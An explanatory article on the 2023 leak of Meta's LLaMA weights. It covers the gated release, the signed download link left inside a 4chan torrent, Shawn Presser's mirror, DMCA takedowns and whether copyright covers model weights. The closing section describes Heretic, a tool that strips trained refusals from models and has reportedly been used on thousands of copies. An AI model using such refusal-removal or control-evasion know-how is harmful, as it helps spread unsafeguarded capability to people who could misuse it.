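# The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights and what it shows about access lists

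## What model weights are, and how Meta shared LLaMA in February 2023

LLaMA is a family of four language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced on 24 February 2023. A language model is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next, word by word. OpenAI had put one, ChatGPT, on a public website three months earlier. Meta instead invited researchers to apply and sent the models' files to the applicants it approved. Within days somebody posted those files on the message board 4chan, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald carried in May 2023, and Meta never regained control of them.

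An access list is the set of people or institutions a developer has approved to receive a model. How useful the list is to the developer depends a good deal on what those on it receive.

### Weights, and three ways to share them

Training a language model means running it on a very large body of text and adjusting billions of numbers, a little at a time, so that its predictions improve. The final numbers are the model's weights, which many papers call parameters. The weights contain everything the model has learned, so anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer. The code that loads the weights is short by comparison and often public. Meta shared LLaMA's code publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but it was of little use without the weights.

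Weights take a lot of computing to produce but are easy to copy. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA*, Meta's paper on the models, that training the largest one took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 processors. They estimate that the whole project used that many processors for about five months. At two bytes per weight, the largest model is a folder of files totaling about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk.

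A developer can let other people use a model without giving them the weights. Under hosted access, users send requests to a model that runs on machines the developer or its cloud provider controls, and they get back only the answers. OpenAI shared GPT-3 and ChatGPT this way. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* points out that this allowed OpenAI to control applications and filter out violent or sexual content. With open weights, the developer lets anyone download the files, usually under a licence with some conditions. Meta chose a gated release for LLaMA, in which the developer gives copies of the weights only to applicants it has approved.

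| After release, can the developer... | Hosted access | Gated release | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| watch how people use the model? | Yes, it can log every request | No | No |
| change the model people are using? | Yes, for everyone at once | No, it can only offer a new version | No, it can only offer a new version |
| cut a user off? | Yes, by closing the account | It can end the licence, but the copy still runs | It can at most end the licence, and the copy still runs |

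The last two columns are nearly the same. In a gated release, the developer chooses who can download the model. After the download, it has a list of names and a contract with each recipient, but no more technical control over the copies than if it had released the model publicly. Whether the model stays within the list then depends on the recipients.

Hosting a model gives its developer much more control than sharing the weights, but it rules out some research. Someone who can only send requests cannot look at the numbers inside a model or retrain it to see what changes. Meta argued along these lines in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), its announcement of the models, saying that limited access had kept researchers from understanding how and why large language models work, and so had slowed efforts to deal with bias, toxic output and false information. The argument is reasonable, and it applies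 to any developer who wants outsiders to examine a model properly. It also means that hosted access, which would have prevented this kind of leak, could not have served the purpose of the release.

### The four models

Meta named the models after their approximate size in billions of weights. The table's figures come from Touvron and colleagues, except the number of weight files per model, which comes from Meta's download script. A token is a word or a piece of one. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, on which guessing would score about 25%.

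| Model | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Weight files | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 6.7 | 1.0 | 1 | 35.1% |
| 13B | 13.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 46.9% |
| 33B | 32.5 | 1.4 | 4 | 57.8% |
| 65B | 65.2 | 1.4 | 8 | 63.4% |

(The script has "30B" for the 33B model, and both names are in use for the same thing.)

Meta designed LLaMA as a family of fairly small models trained on more text than usual. Training this way costs more than is necessary to reach a given level of performance, but the finished model is cheaper to run, which matters more for a release to university labs. The 13B model ran on a single V100, an older Nvidia processor. Meta trained only on publicly available text, about two thirds of it from CommonCrawl, a large archive of web pages, so the training data included no private data from Facebook or Instagram.

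The result that drew most attention was that LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, "on most benchmarks". The paper's tables mostly support this. Touvron and colleagues list GPT-3 scores for seven tests of common-sense reasoning, and LLaMA-13B scores higher on five of them, though on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation, the margin is only 79.2 to 78.9. It also leads by three points on MMLU. The LLaMA models were never at the frontier, however. The original GPT-3 was nearly three years old by then, and a later OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, scored 77.4% on MMLU, well above even the largest LLaMA. The advance was that a model better than the original GPT-3 could now run on hardware that a single lab or a private individual might own.

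As of October 2026, such a model is several generations behind the frontier. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that in 2024 the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models already matched or beat the best closed models of the time on several benchmarks.

LLaMA was also a base model, meaning that Meta had trained it to continue text but not to act as a chat assistant. Chatbot developers usually add a round of training in which people rate the model's answers, and models learn to decline dangerous requests largely during this round. Meta's *LLaMA Model Card*, the data sheet that accompanied the weights, warns that the model "has not been trained with human feedback" and can therefore produce toxic, offensive or false text. Touvron and colleagues gave the models openings that asked for a polite and respectful continuation, then scored the toxicity of what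 followed from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.081 for the smallest model to 0.141 for the largest. They added that their tests were not enough to show the full risks.

LLaMA had no trained refusals to remove, so Meta could not have counted on the model's own behaviour as a second line of defence once the access list failed. Changing that behaviour also took little effort. In the one experiment the paper reports on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small dataset), brief training on examples of instructions raised the 65B model's MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9% and made it better at doing what a user asked.

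### Why Meta asked people to apply

Goldman traces the restriction to the backlash against Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts that Meta's research group released in November 2022 with free access to the weights and a public demo. Scientists soon found that it cited papers that did not exist and wrote fluently about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta shut it down after three days of criticism. When somebody later asked Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, why LLaMA was not open to all, he said that the last time Meta had made a model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face".

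By this account, Meta required applications at least partly to protect itself from criticism. That can't be the only reason, since Meta had already made researchers apply for an earlier model, OPT-175B, half a year before Galactica. Still, LeCun's answer raises the question of how far Meta expected the application requirement to keep the weights from spreading. A developer that fears bad publicity may only need the release to look careful, whereas one that fears criminal misuse has to worry about the least trustworthy person on the access list. Goldman also describes Meta's executives disagreeing over lost revenue and over liability if somebody used a model for hacking, but those disagreements took place the following summer and concerned the next model, Llama 2.

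Meta's announcement opens by calling the release public, and its staff seldom used the word "restricted". Guillaume Lample, one of the researchers, wrote on Twitter the same day that the weights for all models "are open and available". Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023) reproduced his post under a headline telling researchers that they could apply. The New York Times report also describes LLaMA as open-source software that Meta gave away, in the same passage that mentions the vetting. A recipient who had read these descriptions might reasonably not have thought of the files as secret.

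### From the form to the files

Applicants started with a Google form linked from the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* code repository. The announcement sent people to the same form by way of the paper. The NZ Herald reported that applicants gave Meta an email address, and that the company vetted them before letting them download the files. A form like this collects what people state about themselves. A university address is decent evidence that its holder has some tie to the university, but it doesn't show who else can log in to the machine where the files will be stored.

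Eligibility was worldwide and broad, covering academic researchers, people affiliated with organisations in government, civil society and academia, and industrial research laboratories. The criteria concerned applicants' affiliations, and Meta asked for no particular standard of security in its announcement. A two-person research group with a shared server qualified on the same terms as a national laboratory. Those left out were mainly hobbyists and companies that wanted to build a product.

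Meta then decided on applications case by case. The announcement includes no criteria beyond the groups just listed, and no information on whether Meta verified applicants' identities. Even if Meta did, the check would not have affected where an applicant kept the files.

Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, in a copy hosted by the software company Wind River, allowed recipients to use the material only for non-commercial research. It prohibited military use, surveillance, biometric processing and any use for nuclear technology. The licence was personal and non-transferable. It ended automatically on any breach, and Meta could also end it at any time by giving notice.

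The licence looks strict, but it never plainly forbids recipients to share the weights, which turned out to be the issue that mattered. It lets them "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for non-commercial research, provided they attach the licence and a copyright notice to any copies they distribute. Taken alone, this seems to let an approved researcher pass the files to a colleague at another university. But nobody may assign or sublicense the licence without Meta's written consent, so the colleague would probably have no right to use the files. Posting them for the entire internet is harder to defend, because recipients also promised not to help third parties put the model to commercial or other barred uses. The word "weights" does not appear in the document; the licence covers "software", which it defines in terms of programs, algorithms and code.

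The licence also lacked three clauses that one might expect in a contract over something confidential. Recipients did not have to store the files securely, tell Meta if they lost control of them, or delete them when the licence ended. The licensee could be "your employer or other entity", so a single agreement could cover a whole organisation, with no limit on how many of its staff might handle the files.

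After approval, Meta emailed a signed download link, a web address containing a code that lets anyone who has it download the files. The server can check that the code is genuine, but the code doesn't identify who sent it. The recipient pasted the link into a small script that Meta supplied. A lightly edited copy of the script on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, has lines for the link, the model sizes wanted and the destination folder, but none for a name, an account or a password. The link contains an asterisk, which the script replaces with the name of each file. One link therefore opened all four models, and someone whose project needed only the smallest could fetch the largest by editing one line. A recipient could share LLaMA by forwarding the email, without copying 130 gigabytes of files, and a link of this kind was soon in circulation.

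As a last step, the script verified the files' checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from the contents of a file, and a file damaged in transit will almost certainly give a different one. The script fetched a list of the correct values, in a format called MD5, and compared them with those of the files on the disk. This protects a recipient against a broken download, but it doesn't check who the recipient is, so a perfect copy from a stranger also passes. If anything, the checksums helped people who later got the files second-hand, since anyone with a trustworthy copy of Meta's list could confirm that they had the real weights.

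Once the files were downloaded, the user could run the model by starting a sample program and telling it which folder they were in. Meta's instructions include no step at which the program contacts the company or checks for a valid licence, and they don't mention any mark that would distinguish one recipient's copy from another's. After the download, the only remaining safeguard was the contract, which could work only if Meta knew who had broken it.

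### How strict was the vetting, and how many people passed?

There is little evidence of how carefully Meta vetted applicants. Meta said it considered each application individually, and the New York Times also reported that it vetted people before letting them download the weights. But The Decoder wrote shortly after the leak that, according to numerous Reddit comments, Meta gave access "without much questioning". These comments are anecdotes from anonymous users, and people who got in easily have more to post about than people who waited and heard nothing. A real researcher with a university address might also have had an easy time even under a careful process. If the commenters were telling the truth, some people found the process light, but their comments don't show how many unsuitable applicants Meta turned away.

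Some of the approvals were clearly the kind Meta intended. VentureBeat lists Stanford University, whose researchers used the weights for a project called Alpaca, among those Meta approved case by case. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the effort to keep LLaMA behind closed doors "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". He may have meant the vetting, or the hopelessness of containing the files once they were out.

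The only official figure on access to the first LLaMA comes from the announcement of Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. Meta (2023), which offered Llama 2 for commercial use as well as research, reported "more than 100,000 requests for access" to the earlier model. Meta gave no figure for approvals in either that announcement or the one in February, so the access list could have been a small fraction of that length. The count also covers almost five months, and the leak came in the second week, so it doesn't show how long the list was at the time of the leak. Many of the requests may have come from people who had heard of LLaMA only because it leaked.

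Spread evenly over the 144 days, the requests come to about 700 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would have kept about fifteen people busy full time. Meta may have had those people, or it may have left most of the requests unanswered, and the requests are unlikely to have arrived evenly. But at that volume it is hard to check much more than an applicant's address and stated purpose, and ten minutes is not long enough to find out how a laboratory looks after its files.

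## The leak of 3 March 2023 and the first public mirror

LLaMA stayed within its access list for about a week after Meta announced it. It then leaked on 4chan, according to Vincent's (2023) article in The Verge, *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. People post on 4chan without accounts, nearly always anonymously. *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, in Analytics India Magazine, gives the fullest description of the post. A user named "llamanon" posted a torrent of the 7B and 65B models in AI Chatbot General, a thread on the site's technology board where regulars tried out the role-playing abilities of the latest chatbots.

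A torrent is a way of sharing files in which downloaders pass pieces to one another. Whoever starts one publishes a short description of the files, with a checksum for each piece, and needs to upload only one full copy in total, spread among many people. The other users then hold all the pieces between them, so the original poster can go offline permanently. Meta therefore could not stop the sharing by getting a central server shut down.

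More than one torrent was soon circulating. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* mentions "a variety" of them. This may explain why Analytics India Magazine lists only two of the models, while people who downloaded a LLaMA torrent that weekend wrote as if theirs held all four.

A link to the torrent also appeared on Meta's own GitHub page. Anyone can propose a change to a public GitHub project by opening a pull request, which everyone can read before the owner decides whether to accept it. According to Analytics India Magazine, somebody opened a pull request titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", which gave the torrent link along with Meta's application form. The magazine took this as a dig at the application process. The proposal made some technical sense, since Meta was sending up to 235 gigabytes from its own server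 to every researcher it approved. A second pull request offered a torrent of an alternative set of weights.

The link probably stayed on Meta's page through the weekend. CyberScoop described the proposal in the present tense in an article that also quotes a newsletter from Monday 6 March. Neither outlet names the person who opened the pull request, who may have been llamanon.

### Thursday or Friday

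Most reports date the post to Friday 3 March, including those in The Verge, Computing (*Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*) and CyberScoop. Analytics India Magazine dates it to about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday 2 March (16:15 UTC). Time zones don't explain the difference, because it was still Thursday everywhere in Europe and the Americas at that moment.

The Thursday time is probably the better one for the first post. Analytics India Magazine is the only outlet that gives a time of day, and it also names the user and the thread, which suggests its writer had looked at the thread. Computing relied on The Verge for much of its story, so its date adds little independent evidence. The Friday date may be when the link spread beyond 4chan or was posted again. But a single magazine could have made a mistake, and 3 March remains the usual date. The choice matters mainly for working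 out how long Meta had to react.

### The link inside the torrent

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, started downloading the torrent that weekend. On 6 March he gave The Verge a written interview, which he also published on GitHub, where his username is shawwn. His torrent program estimated that the download would take more than 16 hours. He didn't want to wait, so he looked through the files he already had and found a working download link, the one Meta had sent to whoever leaked the model.

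Presser (2023) wrote in *llama-dl*, the GitHub project he set up that night, that the torrent included the script into which applicants pasted their signed links. The leaker had apparently shared the whole download folder with the link still in the script. Presser called this an accident, and it is hard to see why anyone would do it on purpose, since Meta could use the link to trace the person it was meant for.

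Presser tried the link, and Meta's server sent him the files at up to 220 megabytes per second. Within about half an hour he was experimenting with LLaMA. He then announced a "secret cheat code" on Twitter and put a version of the script on GitHub so that others could use the same link. He wrote that he was shocked that nobody seemed to have noticed the link still worked.

By his account, Meta closed the link within two hours after he told people about it. He recorded the closure on the project page at 2:43 am on Sunday.

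| US Central time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Friday 24 February | Meta announces LLaMA and invites applications |
| Thursday 2 March, about 10:15 am | llamanon posts the torrent, by Analytics India Magazine's time |
| Friday 3 March | Date of the post according to The Verge and CyberScoop |
| Night of 4–5 March | Presser announces the link |
| Sunday 5 March, 2:43 am | Presser notes that Meta has closed the link |
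| Sunday 5 March, 3:58 am | Presser notes that his mirror is ready |

The link stayed live for about 64 hours after the torrent appeared if llamanon posted it at the Thursday time, or for between 27 and 51 hours if they posted it on Friday. Either way, anyone who looked inside the torrent had more than a day to download LLaMA directly from Meta.

The link stopped working about two hours after Presser drew attention to it, in the middle of a Saturday night. Meta probably disabled it, since a signed link can carry an expiry time but expiry at that moment would be quite a coincidence. Meta could evidently act quickly, so the earlier delay was most likely because it hadn't noticed the leak. Hardly anyone seems to have used the link before the announcement, and two or three downloads would look much like a researcher retrying over a bad connection. After the announcement, a hundred full downloads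 would have moved about 23.5 terabytes through one recipient's link. A traffic alarm could easily have missed the early downloads and caught the later ones, and an employee could also have learned of the leak from Twitter.

To find the link sooner, somebody at Meta would have had to open the torrent and read the script. This takes little work, since a torrent program can download one small file without the rest. Meta hasn't explained the delay. Staff may not have read the script, or they may have read it and not got the link closed, or they may have had some reason to leave it open.

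By Sunday morning, Meta had closed the one route that ran through its own server, but it could not shut down the torrent. Analytics India Magazine wrote after the weekend that Meta seemed to have taken no action, as the torrent was still available, but the torrent's availability doesn't show that.

### The mirror

Presser had expected Meta to close the link, and he already had the files. He needed somewhere to host a mirror, a copy on another server. Presser told The Verge that this is normally expensive for a large model, because storage companies charge for every gigabyte downloaded. At an assumed five cents per gigabyte, each complete download of LLaMA would cost the host about $12, and a thousand would cost about $12,000. R2, a storage service from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, did not charge for downloads. When the link stopped working, Presser copied everything to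 R2 and changed his script to fetch the files from there.

Presser told The Verge that the copying took 90 minutes. His two notes on the project page are only 75 minutes apart, but he was already copying when he wrote the first, so the accounts roughly agree. Even over 90 minutes, the copying required an average of about 44 megabytes per second. Few home connections can upload that fast, so he was presumably working from a rented server.

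The full set of files came to 235,164,838,073 bytes. This is about the size one would expect, since the four models have 117.4 billion weights between them, and two bytes for each makes 234.8 billion bytes. Dividing the total by a download speed gives the time each route took:

| Route | Speed (million bytes per second) | Time for all four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's server, at its fastest | 220 | 18 minutes |
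| Meta's server, Presser's measured run | 203 | 19 minutes |
| Presser's mirror, measured run | 40 | 98 minutes |
| Torrent on 4 March | 11 | 6 hours |
| Torrent, as Presser described it in the interview | 4 or less | more than 16 hours |

The two download times that Presser measured are the most reliable figures. He timed the download from Meta's server at 19 minutes and 21 seconds, although on the same page he gave an average speed of 120 megabytes per second, at which it would have taken 33 minutes. After moving the files, he timed the download from the mirror at 98 minutes on a server in Chicago. He calculated the six-hour figure for the torrent from its speed on 4 March.

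The two torrent times differ a lot, but both could be right. A torrent is slow while few people have the files, and it speeds up as more people finish downloading and start uploading. An estimate of 16 hours early in the download could have fallen to six later the same day. Speeds would also have varied between users.

The mirror's main advantage over the torrent was convenience. Users no longer had to find a torrent or install a program for it, and the download didn't depend on strangers leaving their computers on. For many people the mirror was not much faster, because a home connection of 100 megabits per second can receive at most 12.5 megabytes per second and would need more than five hours from either source. Presser's announcement of the mirror had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview. He assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models but gave no count.

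Presser argued that he had made little difference to the leak, because the torrent "isn't going anywhere" and determined hackers could get the weights anyway. This seems right for determined hackers. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a Twitter user who had finished the torrent and was running the 7B model on 4 March, before the mirror existed. If Meta had closed the link on Friday, Presser could still have uploaded the files when his own torrent finished, less than a day later than he did.

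The argument is weaker for everybody else. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Presser's script also made it available to people who were curious but not especially determined, though the script didn't help researchers whose employers would insist on a proper licence.

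Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, objected to the leak for a different reason. She told The Verge that releasing anything becomes harder when people ignore a developer's good-faith attempt to share a technology. Her point applies to Presser as well as to llamanon. Presser knew that the link was private and conceded that using it might be illegal. But he doubted that Meta would go after people for using something it advertised as "open source", because doing so would hurt its reputation among researchers. He had some reason to think so, since Meta's own staff had called the weights open and available.

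### Was it the real model?

The files in the folder labelled LLaMA on 4chan might have been fake, incomplete or altered, and weight files in the format Meta used can carry code that runs when someone loads them. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's authenticity or origin. It came close to confirming the leak to Vice, whose *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta did not deny it and quotes a spokesperson who said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

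Outsiders supplied better evidence that the leak was genuine. The Verge reported that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, had compared the leaked version with the official model distributed by Meta and found that they matched. Other researchers who had downloaded the leak also told The Verge that it was legitimate. The article doesn't explain how Di Ferrante obtained the official files or what method he used.

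Presser made a second check and described it in enough detail for others to repeat while the link lasted. He downloaded the files from Meta's server, then pointed a torrent program at the folder as though he were resuming a download. Such a program then computes the checksum of every piece on the disk, compares it with the one in the torrent's description, and fetches whatever doesn't match. Presser's program had nothing to fetch and immediately began uploading to other users, so the files in the torrent were the same as those on Meta's server. This is probably stronger evidence than Di Ferrante's comparison, because there is no doubt that the official copy came from Meta.

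Early users might still have suspected a fake because the output was so poor. For several days, Presser recalled, the consensus on Twitter was that LLaMA was bad. He blamed Meta's sample program. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, picks one. Presser thought that Meta's default settings made the choice too random. They also included no penalty for repetition, so the model tended to repeat itself. After he changed the sampler, the same weights produced a long autobiography of the android Data from *Star Trek* with most of the details correct. This was one enthusiast's impression and he ran no benchmark, but it could explain the poor output even if the files were genuine.

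Di Ferrante's result may also help show whether Meta could trace a copy of the weights. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the leaker had left a "unique identifier code" in the leaked model, and that Meta had put it there to catch leakers. This sounds like a weight fingerprint, a mark in each recipient's copy of the weights that identifies the recipient if the copy leaks. If Di Ferrante's official copy was issued to someone other than the leaker and matched the leaked files byte for byte, the weights carried no such mark. The code was most likely the signed link in the script, which the leaker could have deleted with a text editor.

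### What is known of the leaker

Nobody has publicly identified llamanon. Presser thought Meta could find the person easily, because staff had probably generated a separate link for each approved applicant and could search their list for the one in the torrent. He was guessing at the procedure, though it fits Meta's practice of emailing links to individual applicants. If he was right, Meta could have looked up a name from the first day of the leak. The company did not say in its statements to reporters that March whether it had done so.

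Meta could have learned from a match only whose link it was. The recipient could have forwarded the email, or kept the folder on a machine that colleagues or students also used. Somebody could have broken into an account. Meta's licence allowed an employer to be the licensee, so several people in one organisation might have had a legitimate reason to handle the same files. The name on the application could also have been false.

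Some people speculated at the time that a Meta employee was responsible. Presser disagreed, saying that the company had sent the link to an approved outsider who "took it upon themselves to leak the model". He inferred this from the link and had no direct knowledge of the person. The inference is reasonable because an employee with access to the files would hardly need an applicant's link to get them. But the link would look the same if an employee had used it to shift suspicion onto an applicant, or if the approved applicant had been careless and someone else had posted the files.

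The recipient's institution and the motive for the leak are also unknown. The thread llamanon chose was full of people who wanted chatbots to play with, so the simplest guess is that llamanon wanted to share a new one with them. The pull request reads more like mockery of Meta's application process, but it is evidence of llamanon's motive only if llamanon wrote it.

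## Meta's attempts to remove the copies

After the leak, Meta began asking websites to take down copies, but it kept its release policy and continued to accept applications. The spokesperson who complained to Vice about people circumventing the approval process also said that the current strategy let the company "balance responsibility and openness". Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices.

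Keeping the application form open made some sense, since closing it would not have brought back any copies. But honest applicants still had to fill in the form, wait, and accept a non-commercial licence to get files that anyone else could download with Presser's script.

### The first notices

By 7 March, Vice was reporting that Meta appeared to be filing takedown requests, which are demands under a US copyright law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), that a website remove material. Vice cited a message that Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had posted online while warning users not to upload LLaMA weights. According to the message, which Vice described as a GitHub staff update about a user's repository, Meta had requested the removal of a "published model".

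The message more likely came from Hugging Face. One of its employees, osanseviero, posted nearly the same words in *Legal issue(s)*, on a project page on Hugging Face's site, with "published Space" in place of "published model". People publish both models and Spaces, which are small hosted applications, on Hugging Face. Its chief executive would also have had little reason to announce another company's takedowns. The mistake is easy to make because GitHub and Hugging Face both call a project a repository, and Meta pursued copies on both. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users promptly put the model on both sites and that Meta filed takedown requests.

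In the same post, osanseviero asked Meta and the project's owner to discuss the request in public, and linked to a discussion on another user's copy of LLaMA. Somebody replied that the link was dead, presumably because Hugging Face or the uploader had removed that copy, so an individual upload could disappear fairly quickly once Meta complained.

### The notice against Presser's repository

On 20 March, fifteen days after Presser's mirror went up, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about it through a contractor, OpSec Online. OpSec identified the property only as LLaMA, with a link to the February announcement, and did not mention weights or name any file. The phrase "Meta Properties" appears in both the notice and the Hugging Face message, so OpSec had probably written to Hugging Face too.

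The notice listed one address, Presser's llama-dl, but GitHub disabled 403 repositories. The other 402 were forks, copies of a project that other users make in their own accounts. GitHub normally leaves forks alone unless the complainant lists them, because their owners may have changed them or have a right to the material. GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* allows an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories if the complainant declares that it has reviewed a representative number of forks and believes that all or most of them infringe as much as the original. OpSec included that declaration, using the guide's wording.

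GitHub mostly removed a way of finding LLaMA. Presser's repository held only the download script, and OpSec's notice did not mention Cloudflare, which stored the files. Anyone who had already saved the script could keep using it as long as the files stayed on Cloudflare.

### Why a notice can't stop a torrent

A website that hosts other people's files may have to pay damages if those files infringe copyright. GitHub puts these damages at up to $150,000 per claim. The DMCA protects hosts from this liability if they follow a set procedure, so they have a strong incentive to comply.

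The copyright owner starts the procedure by sending GitHub a notice under penalty of perjury. GitHub checks that the notice is complete but leaves the parties to settle whether the claim is valid. If the complaint covers only part of a repository, the user gets about one business day to change it. If it covers everything, GitHub disables the repository without that delay. The user can then send a counter-notice stating that the removal was a mistake. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, GitHub then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner has begun a legal action. A company can therefore get material taken down by sending a notice, but if the user sends a counter-notice, the company has to sue to keep it down.

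A torrent has no central host that Meta could have asked to remove the files, and outsiders can usually see only the IP addresses of the people sharing them. Meta could have complained to websites that listed the torrent, but a listing is a line of text that anybody can post again.

A copyright owner could also pressure internet providers. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reports that record labels won about $47 million from the provider Grande Communications in late 2022 because it had not cut off customers who repeatedly pirated music. Grande appealed. Even a successful case takes years, and customers who lose their connection still have the files they downloaded.

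### The counter-notice and its four arguments

A draft counter-notice for llama-dl, dated 31 March 2023, is public. It contains four arguments, and the fields for the sender's name and address are blank. The text above it is an instruction to draft a reply on the basis that copyright does not cover neural networks trained on public data, which suggests that a chatbot wrote the draft.

The weakest argument concerns the training data. LLaMA learned from publicly available text, most of which, according to the draft, is in the public domain and so belongs to nobody. But "publicly available" only means that people can read the text, and most web pages are still under copyright. Even when source material is free to use, a person can hold copyright in something new they make from it.

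The draft also argues that a neural network learns facts and ideas, which copyright does not protect. This is right about facts, but an encyclopedia is also full of facts, and copyright still protects its wording. The draft still has to show that weights contain nothing comparable to that wording.

Another argument in the draft is that the merger doctrine applies to LLaMA because its information and its expression are inseparable. Under this doctrine, US courts refuse to protect an expression when there are only one or two ways to express the idea, because whoever owned the expression would in effect own the idea. But there are many ways to write down what LLaMA can do. If Meta trained the same network again from a different random starting point, it would get different weights that worked about as well.

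The draft's best argument is that weights are the functional output of a mathematical process and contain no creative expression. US copyright protects original work by human authors, and nobody at Meta chose any of the 65 billion numbers in the largest model. The cost of producing the weights does not strengthen the case for copyright either. The US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that labour alone does not create copyright.

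Meta would probably base its case for copyright on its researchers' choices about which texts to use and in what proportions, how to build the network, and when to stop training. Copyright can protect an original selection of material, and it protects computer programs even though they are functional, so the usefulness of weights doesn't rule out copyright. Photographers also let a machine form the picture, and they still own the copyright because of their decisions about framing and light. But those decisions are visible in the photograph, while it is hard to point to anything in a list of numbers and call it a researcher's expression. The argument against copyright seems stronger, but a judge could reasonably disagree.

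Whether copyright protects weights matters because the DMCA takedown procedure covers only copyright. GitHub does not accept DMCA notices about other grievances, such as the exposure of sensitive data. If copyright doesn't protect weights, Meta had no basis for using the procedure against copies of them, even if the files had clearly been leaked. The DMCA also bans tools for getting around technical access controls. Meta might have tried to describe its signed link as such a control, but OpSec made no such claim. That ban also applies only if the control protects a copyrighted work.

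### Why the repository came back

Plagiarism Today, summarising a Business Insider article by Kali Hays, reports that the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection. GitHub then restored the material, and Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. This second-hand account doesn't establish that Presser sent the draft as it stands, but it is consistent with the draft's main claim and with GitHub's rules.

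The DMCA's waiting period is measured in business days, so if Presser sent the counter-notice on the date of the draft, GitHub would have restored the repository between 14 and 20 April, about four weeks after disabling it. The forks belonged to other people, who would presumably have had to send their own counter-notices.

GitHub puts material back whenever the complainant fails to sue in time, so the restoration was not a ruling on copyright in weights. *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’* describes the same sequence in an unrelated dispute with the games publisher Take-Two.

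Meta has not explained why it didn't sue. Winning would have removed only a script and left the torrent running, and a judge might have ruled that nobody owns weights. A lawsuit could also have been embarrassing. Plagiarism Today mentions that commentators, including Franklin Graves at IP Watchdog, found it ironic that Meta trained on other people's copyrighted work without permission and then used copyright to protect the resulting model.

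### The law on weights in 2026

As of October 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether copyright protects model weights. The best-known rulings about LLaMA and copyright concern training data. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the use of their books. Barry Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025) reports that the court ruled for Meta in June 2025, finding its use of the books highly transformative. Because of that finding, the authors needed to win decisively on harm to the market for their books, and they did not.

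The same judge, Vince Chhabria, had earlier dismissed a claim that the LLaMA models are themselves infringing versions of the books. Litigation Daily reports that he called the argument "nonsensical".

These rulings help Meta's claim to own the weights only a little. US law does not protect any part of a work that uses other people's material unlawfully, and a finding of fair use removes that objection, at least for these authors' books. But Meta would still have to show that the weights are an original work with a human author, which the judge in *Kadrey* did not need to decide.

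Meta's licences assume that it has rights in the models, but they don't rely on copyright alone. The Llama 3.1 licence, in a copy hosted by the security company CrowdStrike, requires anyone who passes the model on to include Meta's copyright notice. The Llama 4 licence, as a forum user quotes it in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights", which would cover the company if copyright turned out not to apply. A licence can also work as a contract, so Meta may be able to enforce its terms against people who accepted them even if nobody owns the weights. That would not help much against someone who got the files from a torrent and never accepted the terms.

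### Tracing the leaker

Meta could probably trace the leak to one recipient through the link left in the torrent. But to undo the leak, it would have needed to delete every copy, including those on strangers' private disks, and knowing the recipient's name would not have helped it do that. Tracing can still be useful if it lets a developer drop a careless recipient before the next release or makes other recipients more careful.

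There is no public record that Meta sued llamanon or the recipient of the link, or that either was prosecuted or otherwise penalised. Meta may have acted privately, for instance by ending a licence or complaining to an employer. A lawsuit would not have been simple, because the licence never plainly forbade sharing the weights and Meta would have had to prove that the person named on the application had posted them. Other people on the access list therefore had no visible penalty to fear. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, records that two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that June to demand an explanation from Meta itself.

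The copies meanwhile returned to one of the sites that Meta had first approached. In July 2026 Hugging Face was still listing *LLaMA 65B*, a version of the largest 2023 model. Its file format dates from August 2023, so it was made at least five months after the takedown notices. The uploader openly thanks the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for a grant. Another user, PhilLovesCats, offers the same model as *LLaMA 1 65B*, with a one-line command that downloads and starts it. Meta could presumably have both pages removed, at least for a while, but by 2026 it had little reason to pursue a model so far behind the frontier.

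### The Heretic notice

Meta pursued altered copies of its newer models. Heretic is a free program that removes a model's trained refusals. Its creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, claimed that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). In May 2026, the Heretic project announced on Reddit that it had received a legal notice from a firm representing Meta.

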